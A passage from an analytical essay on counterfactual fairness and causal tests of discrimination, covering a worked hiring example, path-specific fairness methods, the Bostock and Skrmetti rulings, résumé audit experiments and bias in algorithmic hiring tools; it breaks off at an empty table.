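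Russell and colleagues use an example about car insurance to explain why the employer has to know an applicant's group to treat her fairly. Suppose aggressive drivers tend to choose red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. To estimate how aggressive a driver is, the insurer has to treat a red car as weaker evidence of aggression when its owner belongs to that race.

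### What the definition holds fixed

Kasirzadeh and Smart write that counterfactual fairness requires the supposition that "everything else remains the same for that individual". This is a misreading, and it would reverse the verdict on Ruth's employer. If her neighbourhood and experience stayed the same, she would score 70 in either group, and the formula would pass the test. Russell and colleagues hold constant only what does not causally depend on the protected attribute. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, also correctly state that the exogenous variables, meaning the background factors, keep their values.

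Kasirzadeh and Smart also print the formula with A = a′ instead of A = a at the end of the right-hand side. This may be a slip, but it makes the right-hand side describe somebody else. A person outside Ruth's group with the same neighbourhood and experience would have u = −10 and v = −2, meaning a worse neighbourhood and less experience than is usual outside the group. Ruth lives in a better neighbourhood than is usual within her group and has the usual amount of experience. The definition compares Ruth only with herself, not with someone who has the same file but different background factors.

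A survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), still repeats the misreading, describing counterfactual fairness as changing a person's demographic information while her other attributes remain constant. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that if we ignore the connections between features in this way, we can no longer distinguish counterfactual fairness from individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar predictions.

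Correcting the misreading does not answer Kasirzadeh and Smart's main objection, that the method may need an incoherent theory of what race is. But it does mean that we can't criticise counterfactual fairness for ignoring the effects of race on a person's life, since the method counts every one of those effects against the prediction.

### Predicting success in law school

Russell and colleagues tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They set out to predict students' first-year average grade from their race, sex, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Because they believed that race and sex affected all the grades and scores, they could not use the earlier grades or exam scores without adjusting them.

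They built two fair predictors. For the first, they assumed that each student has some unrecorded amount of "knowledge" that race and sex do not affect. They estimated this amount from the student's record and based the prediction on it. For the second, they predicted earlier grades and exam scores from race and sex alone, and kept only the part of each student's results that this left unexplained, much as we found u and v for Ruth.

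| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | grades, exam score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Fair, with knowledge | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, with unexplained parts | unexplained parts of grades and exam score | 0.918 |

The error is the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between predicted and actual first-year averages that gives extra weight to large misses. The two fair predictors have errors about 5% and 6% higher than the full predictor's. Russell and colleagues describe this as a small sacrifice of accuracy. Even that may overstate the loss, because they measured accuracy against first-year averages they believed to be biased, and a predictor that removes the bias will disagree with biased grades more often.

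They also checked whether the two ordinary predictors depended on race or sex. They assumed the model with knowledge was true and used it to generate students' records, both as they were and as they would have been if the students had been of a different race or sex. The full predictor's results changed when race changed but hardly changed when sex did, because sex had very little effect on grades and exam scores in the model. The unaware predictor showed a similar pattern but came closer to being fair.

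This check doesn't show whether the model is right. The model's most doubtful assumption is that race has no effect on knowledge. If Black students more often attend schools with few resources, they may arrive at law school knowing less than they otherwise would. Someone who treats knowledge as a background factor holds that loss fixed.

### Calling a pathway fair

Many people think counterfactual fairness is too strict because it rules out every effect of a protected attribute. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) give the example of admissions at Berkeley, where they say the effect of sex through choice of department was not unfair. They propose changing the protected attribute only along the pathways the user considers unfair. If the user considers every pathway unfair, their criterion is the same as counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness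 and their Consequences* (2022) notes.

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) also treats discrimination as an effect along certain disallowed pathways. This requires a mixed counterfactual, written Y(a, M(a′)), which is the outcome if the attribute had the value a while the mediator M had the value it would have had under a′. For example, the second row of Ruth's table combines the neighbourhood she would have had outside the group with the experience she has as a member. Such mixtures can also occur in reality. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a nicotine patch, which exposes a person to as much nicotine as a smoker and as little smoke as a non-smoker.

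The user of either method has to say which pathways are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser call this "a domain specific issue". They think it may be fair for a construction company to use a fitness test on which men do better, but not for an accounting firm. In a later paper with Daniel Malinsky, *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018), they decline to defend any particular choice and offer a method that works with whichever one the user makes. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise leaves the choice to ethical standards and context.

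Nabi and Shpitser's analysis of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows how the result can depend on that choice. They assumed, for illustration, that it is fair to use prior convictions even if race influences them, and counted only the direct effect of race as discrimination. They did not have the tool's formula, so they built an approximation from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. In this model, a white defendant's odds of being classified as likely to reoffend would be 2.1 times as high if he had been Black with the same convictions. Someone who thinks convictions partly reflect unequal policing would also count the effect through convictions, and could get a different figure from the same records.

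One reason for allowing the effect through departments at Berkeley, given in an appendix to *Counterfactual Fairness*, is that applicants choose their own department. This reason is a moral claim about responsibility, and it would be less persuasive if women had avoided some departments because those departments treated them badly.

#### When one mediator affects another

It may be necessary to judge whole pathways instead of single variables. Suppose that Ruth's group has less experience partly because there are fewer jobs in the neighbourhoods where its members live. We can represent this by replacing the equation for experience with E = 3 − A + 0.05N + v. The average gap is still two years, but one of them now comes from where people live. Ruth's record gives v = −0.5, and if everything responds she still scores 84. Her 14 extra points now arrive by three routes:

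| Pathway | Points |
|---|---|
| Group → neighbourhood → score | 4 |
| Group → neighbourhood → experience → score | 5 |
| Group → experience → score | 5 |

Someone who objects only to the effects of where people live would add the first two figures. Ruth would then have five years of experience, score 79, and pass. But if we treat experience as a single item and hold it at four years, she scores 74 and fails.

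Niki Kilbertus and colleagues took the second approach in 2017, when they introduced resolving variables. A variable is resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way that the user accepts as non-discriminatory. Any pathway that passes through a resolving variable is acceptable, and an effect that reaches the decision some other way is "unresolved discrimination". If the employer declares experience resolving, the middle and last rows of the table both become acceptable, even if the employer would never have defended the effect of living far from work. The user makes fewer judgments than with the pathway methods, but each one covers more pathways.

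Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim ask the user for a "business necessity" set, a list of variables whose influence the decision-maker may justify by the needs of the business. Only differences that arise through these variables may remain. The term comes from American law on disparate impact, which means a disproportionate effect on a protected group. As the philosopher Lily Hu explains in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), a company can defend such an effect by showing that the characteristics it uses are relevant to its legitimate purposes. The plaintiff can then propose another system that serves those purposes with less impact. A list of permitted variables leaves out this step. Ruth's employer might be entitled to look for skilled workers but still have to judge skill by a practical test instead of years of experience.

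#### Effects that cancel out

Letting everything respond to the change can hide discrimination if two effects cancel out. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, discusses an example from Plečko and Bareinboim in which workers of one gender perform one unit worse on average and their employer pays them one unit extra. If a worker's gender changed and her performance changed with it, her pay would stay the same. But if we hold her performance fixed, her pay changes by the one-unit bonus.

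Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, replies that the definition was meant for building predictions, whereas the example uses it to judge existing salaries. He adds that people who consider the difference in performance fair can use a pathway version of the definition. Both replies are reasonable, but an auditor who has only the total effect still won't find the bonus.

#### Correcting a record

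After choosing the unfair pathways, the user still has to decide how to remove their effects. Nabi and Shpitser average over the possible values of the affected mediators, which loses information about the individual. For Ruth, an average would ignore the ten points by which her neighbourhood's rating exceeds what is usual for her group. Chiappa and Gillam instead correct the mediator. They would change Ruth's neighbourhood rating from 50 to 70, which removes the effect of her group and keeps the ten points.

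They tested this on records of 48,842 people, predicting from sex and other features whether someone earned more than $50,000. They treated the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair, and allowed its other effects through education, occupation and working hours. At one stage of training, the correction reduced accuracy from about 83% to 79%. With further training, the corrected predictions fell to 74% accuracy, which they say is no better than that of a predictor that has learned nothing. A critic who thinks that women's occupations also reflect discrimination would have to remove the effect through occupation too, which would probably reduce accuracy further.

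### Should Ruth's experience change?

The main argument for holding Ruth's experience fixed is that experience helps people do the job. She might have had six years of it if she weren't in the group, but her customers will be dealing with someone who has four. Silva takes this kind of worry seriously. A bank that lends to a business owner based on how she would do without prejudice may not be doing her a favour. If her customers are prejudiced and the business fails, she could end up in debt.

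Other applicants may object too. Someone outside the group with five years of experience and a neighbourhood rated 50 scores 75. If the employer credits Ruth with six years, she scores at least 80 and ranks above this applicant, who has worked longer. The employer may also say that it did nothing to cause the gap.

On the other hand, Ruth may lack those two years of experience because other employers turned away members of her group. If every employer holds experience fixed, those early rejections will lower the scores of people in her group for the rest of their careers, even if every later employer treats equal experience equally. Each employer would help pass on the disadvantage, though no single employer would be responsible for all of it.

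Ruth's four years may also suggest more ability than four years would for someone else. Silva discusses a similar case from Jake Fawkes, Robin Evans and Dino Sejdinovic, about a law school applicant whose disability halves the time she can study. If her grades equal those of an applicant without the disability, she has probably overcome more to get them. Fawkes and colleagues worried that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat her as average. Silva shows that such a predictor can rank her at least as high as the other applicant, assuming the disability never improves anyone's grades and better grades, actual or counterfactual, never lower the prediction.

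Whether this argument helps Ruth depends on why the employer values experience. If years of work mainly show that someone is capable and reliable, the employer has a good reason to allow for the obstacles. But if people learn the job by doing it, Ruth has not learned what the missing two years would have taught her. The employer may be able to tell which is closer to the truth by checking whether current staff from her group do better work than colleagues with the same experience. If they do, a formula that holds experience fixed is inaccurate as well as arguably unfair.

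We can also let through only part of an effect. Suppose an investigation finds that half of the two-year gap came from rejections by employers and half from choices that nobody considers unfair. If we let only the part due to rejections change, Ruth gains a year of experience and five points, and just passes with 75. If only a quarter of the gap came from rejections, she gains half a year and scores 72.5. The decision about her neighbourhood then determines whether she passes, because its four points would take her to 76.5.

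Separating the prediction from what the employer does with it also helps. Silva suggests that institutions could share the risk when an applicant's chances are worse for reasons outside her control, for instance through public funds that cover part of a loan. Ruth's employer could similarly let her experience change in the counterfactual when deciding whom to hire, and hold it fixed when deciding who can work unsupervised. This would suit a job with a training period, but not an airline captain's job, where the case for counting only hours actually flown is very strong.

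### Hu's criticism

In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Hu accepts that pathway methods improve on tests that keep everything except race the same, but she doubts that anyone can find the right counterfactual. Her example is Jamal, a Black job applicant with a 3.7 grade point average who is in his third year at the mostly Black Pomona High School. To find out whether an employer treated him fairly, we have to compare him with a white counterpart. Hu calls this counterpart Greg and describes three versions of him.

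| How we adjust Jamal's record | Greg's school | Greg's average |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Pomona | 3.7 |
| For the gap between Black and white students at Pomona | Pomona | 3.9 |
| For the national gap | Diamond Ranch, a mostly white school nearby | 3.82 |

We could also use the gap for the state, or for third-year students only. All of these gaps are real, so Hu thinks causal facts don't determine which one to use. She also doubts that anyone's idea of justice covers whether to adjust for the school gap or the national one.

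Her other objection is that the causal model doesn't help us decide what is unfair. If we label some pathways unfair and agree with the method's results, the labels seem right, but only in what she calls a tautological way. If we dislike the results, we change the labels. In both cases, we rely on a prior moral judgment about the outcome. She thinks we should start by asking what outcomes a racially just procedure would produce. She adds that some inequalities, such as the health gap between Black and white Americans, may be unjust whatever caused them.

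The first objection has a fairly good answer, which is that the gaps in Hu's example correspond to different questions. We hold Jamal's school fixed if we use the gap at Pomona, but let Greg's school change if we send him to Diamond Ranch. So we can ask whether the effect of race on which school a student attends should count, and people have views on that. We can also reject some gaps on factual grounds, since a difference in averages is not necessarily an effect of race, and the national gap may be a poor guide to what Jamal's own grades would have been. We are then left with ordinary uncertainty about a number, which we can report as a range.

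As for the charge of tautology, people often revise a principle when they can't accept its result, and the principle can still be useful if it commits them to something in other cases. Suppose the employer wants Ruth to pass, and so decides that the effect of group membership on experience is unfair. Because it can't relabel the pathway for each applicant, it then has to add the same ten points to the score of every member of her group, including people it would rather not hire.

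A causal model can also distinguish cases whose outcomes look the same. One employer might subtract 14 points from everyone in Ruth's group, while another uses the original formula and ends up with the same average gap through neighbourhood and experience. The first employer can stop subtracting points, but the second has to decide what to do about experience, and might achieve more by offering training. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) similarly argue that we need to understand how unfairness spreads through society before we can decide what to do about it. They also see an advantage in having to state one's assumptions.

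These replies defend causal models as a way of applying moral judgments consistently and choosing remedies. They do not show that we can use a model to determine which pathways are unfair. Silva agrees that we can't, and he treats value judgments as part of the input. The replies also don't address Hu's point that some inequalities are unjust whatever their cause. For example, someone who thinks that Ruth's group should hold a fair share of good jobs doesn't need to know what she would have scored.

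### Counterfactual fairness and equal pass rates

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, which anyone with the records can check by counting. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity. If that were true, testers would not need a causal model.

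Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity under certain conditions. The adjusted formula for Ruth's employer, 82 + 5v + 0.2u, depends only on background factors. If u and v have the same distribution in both groups, the scores do too, and the same proportion of each group passes. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the implication for the Berkeley case if there is no confounding, that is, no hidden common cause. But if members of Ruth's group expected rejection, and only those with an unusually high v applied, the adjusted formula would pass a larger share of them than of other applicants.

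But equal hiring rates do not guarantee that each applicant would have received the same decision in the other group. Suppose that half of each group is talented and that group membership does not affect talent. An employer hires the talented applicants from outside Ruth's group and the untalented ones from within it. The employer hires half of each group, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group.

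Rosenblatt and Witter avoid this result by choosing the causal model themselves. They take a prediction that already satisfies parity and treat it as the person's background factor, so changing her group can't alter it. In the example, being hired would count as a fact about an applicant that her group does not affect. Silva objects that giving a number that role in a proof does not make it a real background factor.

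He also shows that data may not be enough to tell whether a prediction is counterfactually fair. Suppose a college grades applicants by how many standard deviations their exam marks are above or below their group's average. If marks follow a bell curve in each group, the grades have the same distribution in both, so parity holds. An applicant one standard deviation above her group's average would get the same grade in the other group if people kept the same relative position there. But if the correlation between the two positions is only 0.5, we would expect her to be half a standard deviation above the other group's average. No experiment can measure this correlation, because nobody can take the exam as a member of both groups.

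The claim of equivalence still appears in later work, including *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) prove a more careful result in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. In their main example, a student's gender and ability affect her coursework, which affects her later grades. Under this model, counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity *at each level of ability*. This is stricter than overall parity and rules out the employer who hires talented people from one group and untalented people from the other.

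Their fair prediction compares each student with others of the same gender and ability. Suppose a girl's predicted grade is higher than those of 70% of girls of her ability. If the grade at that position is 12 for girls and 14 for boys of the same ability, and there are equal numbers of each, she and a boy at the same position both get a fair prediction of 13.

The proof depends on a choice about what to hold fixed. Generali Lince and colleagues keep the student's ability the same but redraw her luck, which includes things like a noisy neighbour who disturbed her homework. In the calculation for Ana, the teacher instead held her five extra marks fixed, including whatever part of them was luck. Redrawing luck seems sensible if we want to know how a system treats students of a certain ability, but it is less suitable for a student who wants to know what would have happened to her, with the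 neighbours she had. People can also disagree about the rest of the model, and Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, notes that people with different causal models can reach different verdicts on the same criterion.

Some methods with "counterfactual" in their name change only the protected attribute. *CAFP* (2026) describes one that averages a model's predictions over the values of that attribute. The method guarantees exact parity if the attribute is independent of the other features and the groups are the same size. Neighbourhood and experience are not independent of Ruth's group, so the guarantee would not apply to her employer's formula. The formula also doesn't use group membership, so averaging over the groups would leave her score at 70.

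Allowing some pathways weakens the link with parity further. Berkeley's unequal admission rates for men and women violate demographic parity and, if there was no confounding, counterfactual fairness too. Someone who accepts the effect through choice of department can still call the admissions fair, because that effect accounts for the gap. If Ruth's employer accepts the effect through experience and corrects only for neighbourhood, members of her group gain four points each but remain ten points behind on average. Fewer of them would probably pass, and to defend that difference the employer would have to defend its decision about experience.

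## What courts and audit experiments keep the same

In American employment law, judges in discrimination cases follow a simple instruction, "to change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". They often do this without a causal model like the one for Ruth's employer. Experimenters who send employers matched job applications use much the same method, and in both settings someone first has to decide what counts as one thing.

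### Two ways to change an employee's sex

The instruction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). Gerald Bostock had worked in child welfare for a Georgia county for ten years when he joined a gay softball league. Soon afterwards, the county fired him for conduct "unbecoming" an employee. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to fire people because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The list does not include sexual orientation, so he had to argue that the county had fired him because of his sex. The county did not dispute at this stage that it had fired him for being gay. The Court ruled six to three for him, and also for a gay skydiving instructor and a transgender funeral home employee.

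The justices assumed for the sake of argument that "sex" meant only the biological distinction between male and female. Unlike the thick and thin constructionists, they therefore didn't need to argue about what sex is, but they still disagreed about what else to change along with it.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority in *Bostock*, imagined two employees who are both attracted to men and whom their employer sees as identical except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer fires only the man, his sex is a but-for cause of his dismissal, meaning that he would have kept his job had he been a woman. *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, by Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, quotes a similar example that Bostock's side used in the oral argument, in which two employees each tell their employer that they have just married their partner Bill.

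The employers objected that this comparison changes both Bostock's sex and his sexual orientation, because a woman attracted to men is straight. To isolate the effect of his sex, they said, we should hold his sexual orientation fixed and compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom the county would also have fired. Justice Samuel Alito agreed in his dissent, and listed all four combinations of sex and attraction to show what such an employer objects to.

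| Employee | Attracted to | Sexual orientation | Employer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man (Bostock) | men | gay | fires |
| Woman | men | straight | keeps |
| Woman | women | gay | fires |
| Man | women | straight | keeps |

The majority compares the first row with the second, and the employers compare the first with the third. Nobody disputes any of the four decisions. Alito pointed out that the two employees who lose their jobs differ in sex and in whom they are attracted to, and share only their sexual orientation. He inferred that orientation was the employer's real motive. He said the majority "loads the dice" by calling the first two employees identical except for sex, because an employer who objects to homosexuality sees a second difference between them. He argued that Title VII lets employers act on any difference it does not list, so an employer may even refuse to hire Scorpios.

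### Why the but-for test cannot choose

We can write the employer's rule with three variables. S is the employee's sex, T is the sex of the people the employee is attracted to, and O is the employee's orientation, which is gay if S and T are the same and straight if they differ. There are two ways to state the rule:

The employer fires the employee if S = T.

The employer fires the employee if O = gay.

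These describe the same rule and fit every possible record of whom the employer fired. But suppose we build a causal model from each. If we hold T fixed in the first model, changing S changes the decision. If we hold O fixed in the second, changing S makes no difference. We change only S in each model, but any two of the three variables determine the third, so changing an employee's sex must also change at least one of the other two.

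*Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court* (Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann, 2022) uses possible worlds to make this point. "Attracted to men" and "attracted to the same sex" describe one feature of Bostock at two levels of detail, and neither description is more accurate. A judge applying the but-for test has to pick one, and so has to know already which women count as relevantly like Bostock. But that depends on what sex discrimination is, which the test was supposed to determine.

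They argue that the Court borrowed the test from tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, without what makes it work there. Suppose a driver going 65 miles per hour in a 25 zone hits a child in a crosswalk. Whether the child would have escaped if the driver had not been going 65 depends on how fast he would have been going instead. The child would probably have escaped at 25, but probably not at 70. A court compares the actual speed with 25 because the driver had a duty to keep to the limit.

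The duty also determines when the supposed change begins. Suppose the child ran out 40 feet ahead of the car, which needs 30 feet to stop from 25 miles per hour and 200 feet from 65. We imagine the car travelling at 25 when it is 40 feet away, and conclude that it would have stopped in time. If the driver had been going 70 for the previous ten minutes, he would have passed the crosswalk before the child ran out, but that is irrelevant to his liability.

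In tort, a court supposes that the defendant behaved properly, whereas in *Bostock* the Court supposed that the plaintiff had a different sex. It could not look to any duty of the plaintiff's to decide which other facts about him should change too. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann would therefore reverse the order of the questions. A judge would first decide whether the employer's policy was discriminatory, for instance because it reinforced harmful ideas about how men and women should behave, and only then ask whether the employee would have lost the job without it. The judge would still need this second question, the but-for test, because an employer with an anti-gay policy might have fired the same person for stealing.

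This is a better description of how causal reasoning can help, but the justices would still have disagreed. They would have had to decide whether a rule against gay employees enforces an objectionable idea about men, and Alito would presumably have said that this question is irrelevant under Title VII. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann say that they are not offering a full theory of discrimination.

### Defending the majority

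The majority had a good argument from consistency for its comparison. Imagine an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. He turns down a qualified woman for a mechanic's job. He would have hired a man, so this looks like sex discrimination. But the employer could object that comparing her with a man who wants the same job changes two things, her sex and her refusal to follow 1950s gender roles. To hold that refusal fixed, we would have to compare her with a man who wants to be a secretary, whom the employer would also have turned down.

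Hardly anyone would accept this argument, though it has the same structure as the employers' argument about Bostock. Alito wrote that the expectation of being attracted to the opposite sex applies equally to men and women, but so does the expectation of keeping to jobs meant for one's own sex, so his point does not distinguish the cases. The majority answered the appeal to equal treatment by saying that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine has discriminated twice.

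This argument, like Lewis's search for an ordering, starts from a case we agree on and requires the disputed case to follow the same rule. It gives us a reason to hold T fixed, but that reason comes from our confidence that the mechanic suffered discrimination. Someone without that confidence could run the but-for test and still not gain it.

Eidelson (2022) defends the Court's result on different grounds in *Dimensional Disparate Treatment*, while accepting that the but-for test is empty until we have criteria for what to hold constant. On this account, an employer acts because of someone's sex whenever the employer decides based on a fact about where the person stands in the "dimension" of sex, including how their sex relates to other people's. A comparable fact about race would be that someone's race differs from their spouse's.

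Suppose an employer refuses to hire anyone married to a person of another race, and turns down a Black man with a white wife. If he were white and his wife were still white, he would have got the job. If we instead keep the marriage interracial, so that he is white and his wife is Black, he would still have been turned down. Few people would conclude from the second comparison that race had nothing to do with the decision. Eidelson thinks we don't have to choose between the comparisons, because the employer's reason was a fact about the applicant's race either way.

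Eidelson's account may also help with bisexual employees, for whom the majority's test gives an awkward result. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to both men and women, changing his sex and keeping his attractions leaves him bisexual, so he would still be fired. The account's difficulty is saying which facts belong to a dimension. Alito warned that Title VII forbids discrimination because of sex, not because of everything defined by reference to sex, such as a record of sexual harassment. Eidelson could probably exclude that example, since a person of any sex can have such a record, but other cases will be harder to sort.

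Eyer (2021), in *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*, puts more trust in the test. She sees the Court's recent decisions as an opportunity to establish liability wherever an outcome would have been different but for someone's protected status. That rule would be broad and fairly simple, but judges would still have to choose between the second and third rows of the table.

### The same test in a medical case

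Five years later, some of the justices who had agreed in *Bostock* disagreed about how to apply its test. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee law that forbids doctors to give minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, which is distress at a mismatch between one's sex and gender identity. Doctors may still prescribe the drugs to minors for other conditions, such as early puberty. The Court did not decide whether *Bostock* applies outside employment, but the majority argued that applying *Bostock*'s test would not change the result.

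The plaintiffs held the purpose of the treatment fixed. A minor may take testosterone to live as a male only if the minor's biological sex is male. The majority held the diagnosis fixed instead. If we change a transgender boy's biological sex from female to male, he still cannot get testosterone, because he still lacks a diagnosis for which the law permits it.

The dissent gave the example of a girl whose doctor may prescribe drugs to suppress unwanted facial hair. If she were a boy, the dissent said, the law would forbid the same drugs for the same purpose. The majority replied that this depends on what happens to her diagnosis of hirsutism, or male-pattern hair growth. The law forbids the drugs if her diagnosis becomes gender dysphoria but allows them if it becomes early puberty. The majority said that changing Bostock's sex automatically makes him straight, whereas changing the girl's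 sex does not automatically give her any particular diagnosis.

The majority is right that these cases differ, since a person's sex and attractions logically determine their orientation, and nothing similar determines a diagnosis. But this only means a judge has more to choose in the medical case. The dissent held the purpose fixed and let the diagnosis follow from it, while the majority treated the diagnosis as open. Chief Justice John Roberts and Gorsuch were in the majority both times. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan joined them in *Bostock* but dissented in *Skrmetti*.

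### Comparators and material differences

Lawyers often make the same choice by picking a comparator, the real or imagined person with whom they compare someone's treatment. In *Bostock*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that discriminating against a person means treating them worse than others who are "similarly situated". Section 23 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 requires that there be no material difference between the circumstances of the person and those of the comparator. The Act lists sexual orientation as a separate protected characteristic, so a gay employee can compare himself with a straight colleague, but a tribunal still has to decide which other differences between them are material.

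Suppose a firm promotes Tom, who has eight years of experience, over Maya, who has five. If the difference in experience is material, Tom is not a proper comparator, and Maya has to ask how the firm would have treated an imagined man with five years. The tribunal might work that out from how the firm treated men with four and six years. If the difference is not material, because the new job needs no more than three years, Maya can compare herself with Tom.

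"Material" could mean whatever the employer takes into account. An employer could then make almost any difference material by caring about it, as Alito thinks employers may do with Scorpios. Or it could mean whatever the employer has good reason to take into account, and the tribunal would then have to judge whether the reason is good. The first reading makes the comparator easier to identify but gives the employer more control over the result.

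### Audit experiments

In an audit experiment, the tester avoids some of these difficulties by writing the cases herself. She sends decision-makers matched applications that differ only in a signal of a protected attribute, so she knows what else they contain. In a 2004 study, the source of the Maurice and Jerome example, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés that they sent to employers. Mossé and colleagues report that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

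Random assignment made the two groups of applications alike on average, including in their written qualifications, so the difference in callbacks estimates the average effect of the name. The experiment did not compare how one employer would respond to the same application under two different names, since nobody can observe both responses. A rejected applicant could not use that average alone to prove that a particular employer would have called her back under another name.

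Employers also responded more to a better résumé when it had a white name. The size of the gap therefore depends on the résumé quality that the tester holds fixed. Suppose improving a résumé raises callbacks from 8% to 11% under white names and from 6% to 7% under Black names. A tester would report a gap of two percentage points using only weak résumés and four using only strong ones.

Kline and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, sending about 83,000 invented applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies between October 2019 and April 2021. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the data and reports that employers contacted 23–25% of the applicants and discriminated against distinctively Black names in 7% of the positions.

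That last figure shows why an average can mislead. Suppose 93 employers out of 100 ignore names, while the other seven call back 25% of applicants with white names and 5% of those with Black names. The average gap across all 100 is 1.4 percentage points. But an applicant with a Black name faces no disadvantage at most of these firms and a severe one at a few, rather than a small one everywhere.

Kline and colleagues varied several things besides race and sex, including whether the applicant was over 40, had an associate degree or belonged to an LGBTQ club. They chose the other details to make the résumés equally appealing, and gave applicants addresses near the job. A nearby address keeps every applicant's commute short, but as the Brownsville example showed, the same neighbourhood can suggest different things about a Black and a white applicant.

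In their reanalysis, Bommasani and colleagues wanted to know how often every employer rejects the same applicant, but Kline and colleagues had generally not sent exactly the same résumé to more than one position. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also had to choose which résumés to treat as the same applicant's. They counted two résumés as one applicant if eleven features matched, including the name, race, sex and clubs, even if the addresses differed. Someone who thought employers cared about addresses might have counted résumés with different addresses as different applicants.

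#### What else a name tells an employer

A name can also suggest an applicant's class, as in the experiments Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cited. If names differ in how strongly they suggest race and class, the choice of names can change the measured gap even if employers stay the same.

Suppose an employer has a 12% chance of calling an applicant back. That chance falls by two percentage points if the person reading the application thinks she is Black, and by three if the reader thinks she comes from a poor family. The tester can choose among three sets of Black-sounding names. When an applicant has one of the white-sounding names, no readers assume that she is Black and one fifth assume that she comes from a poor family, so the callback rate is 11.4%.

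| Names | Readers who think she is Black | Readers who think her family is poor | Callback rate | Gap from white names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 8.4% | 3.0 points |
| Second set | 90% | 20% | 9.6% | 1.8 points |
| Third set | 50% | 20% | 10.4% | 1.0 point |

The third set understates the effect of being recognised as Black, because half of the readers miss the signal. To find the effect of race among applicants who seem equally well off, the tester should use the second set and adjust for the tenth of readers who miss the signal. To learn what happens to real applicants with the names in the first set, she should use those names and leave the effect of class in the result.

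She can measure the two middle columns by asking a separate group of people what they infer from each name. Their answers inform her choice between the sets, but she still has to say which question she is asking. The same problem arises with other signals, such as when experimenters use an activity like softball to suggest an applicant's sex, because employers may also draw conclusions from it about fitness or teamwork.

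#### Swapping names for a language model

A tester can also swap names in applications that a language model screens. She can do this without arousing suspicion even if the applications are identical except for the name, and she can repeat the test many times to average out random variation in the model's answers. But she still has to choose the job advertisement, the instructions and how selective the model should be, and her result may depend on each of them.

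Suppose the model gives an application 82 points under one name and 80 under another. If it must accept everyone above 60, it accepts both versions. If the job has so many applicants that it can accept only those above 81, it accepts only the first. Someone who recorded only the decisions would find that the name had no effect in the first test and decided the outcome in the second, although each version's score was the same in both tests.

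Adding detail to the application can also have the opposite effect. If the model treats a name as a clue to the applicant's education, the name may matter less once the application lists her degrees. Or the detail may change how the model interprets the name, as an address did for the prosecutors. A test with a one-line description of the applicant therefore can't replace one with a full application and a realistic job. Finding no effect in one of these tests doesn't show that there would be none in the other.

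### Comparing groups position by position

The main study by Bommasani and colleagues, which had no names to swap, used records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The records ran from December 2018 to December 2022, and a single company, pymetrics, had screened all the applications. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees from that of a random set of other people. The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5.

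American regulators compare the rates at which an employer selects members of different groups. Under the "four-fifths rule", a group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is about 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the gap is too small to count as adverse impact.

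The result changed when the researchers examined each position separately.

| | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one such position | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to such positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for general readers, explains how this can happen when a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. We can add numbers by supposing that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job.

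| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
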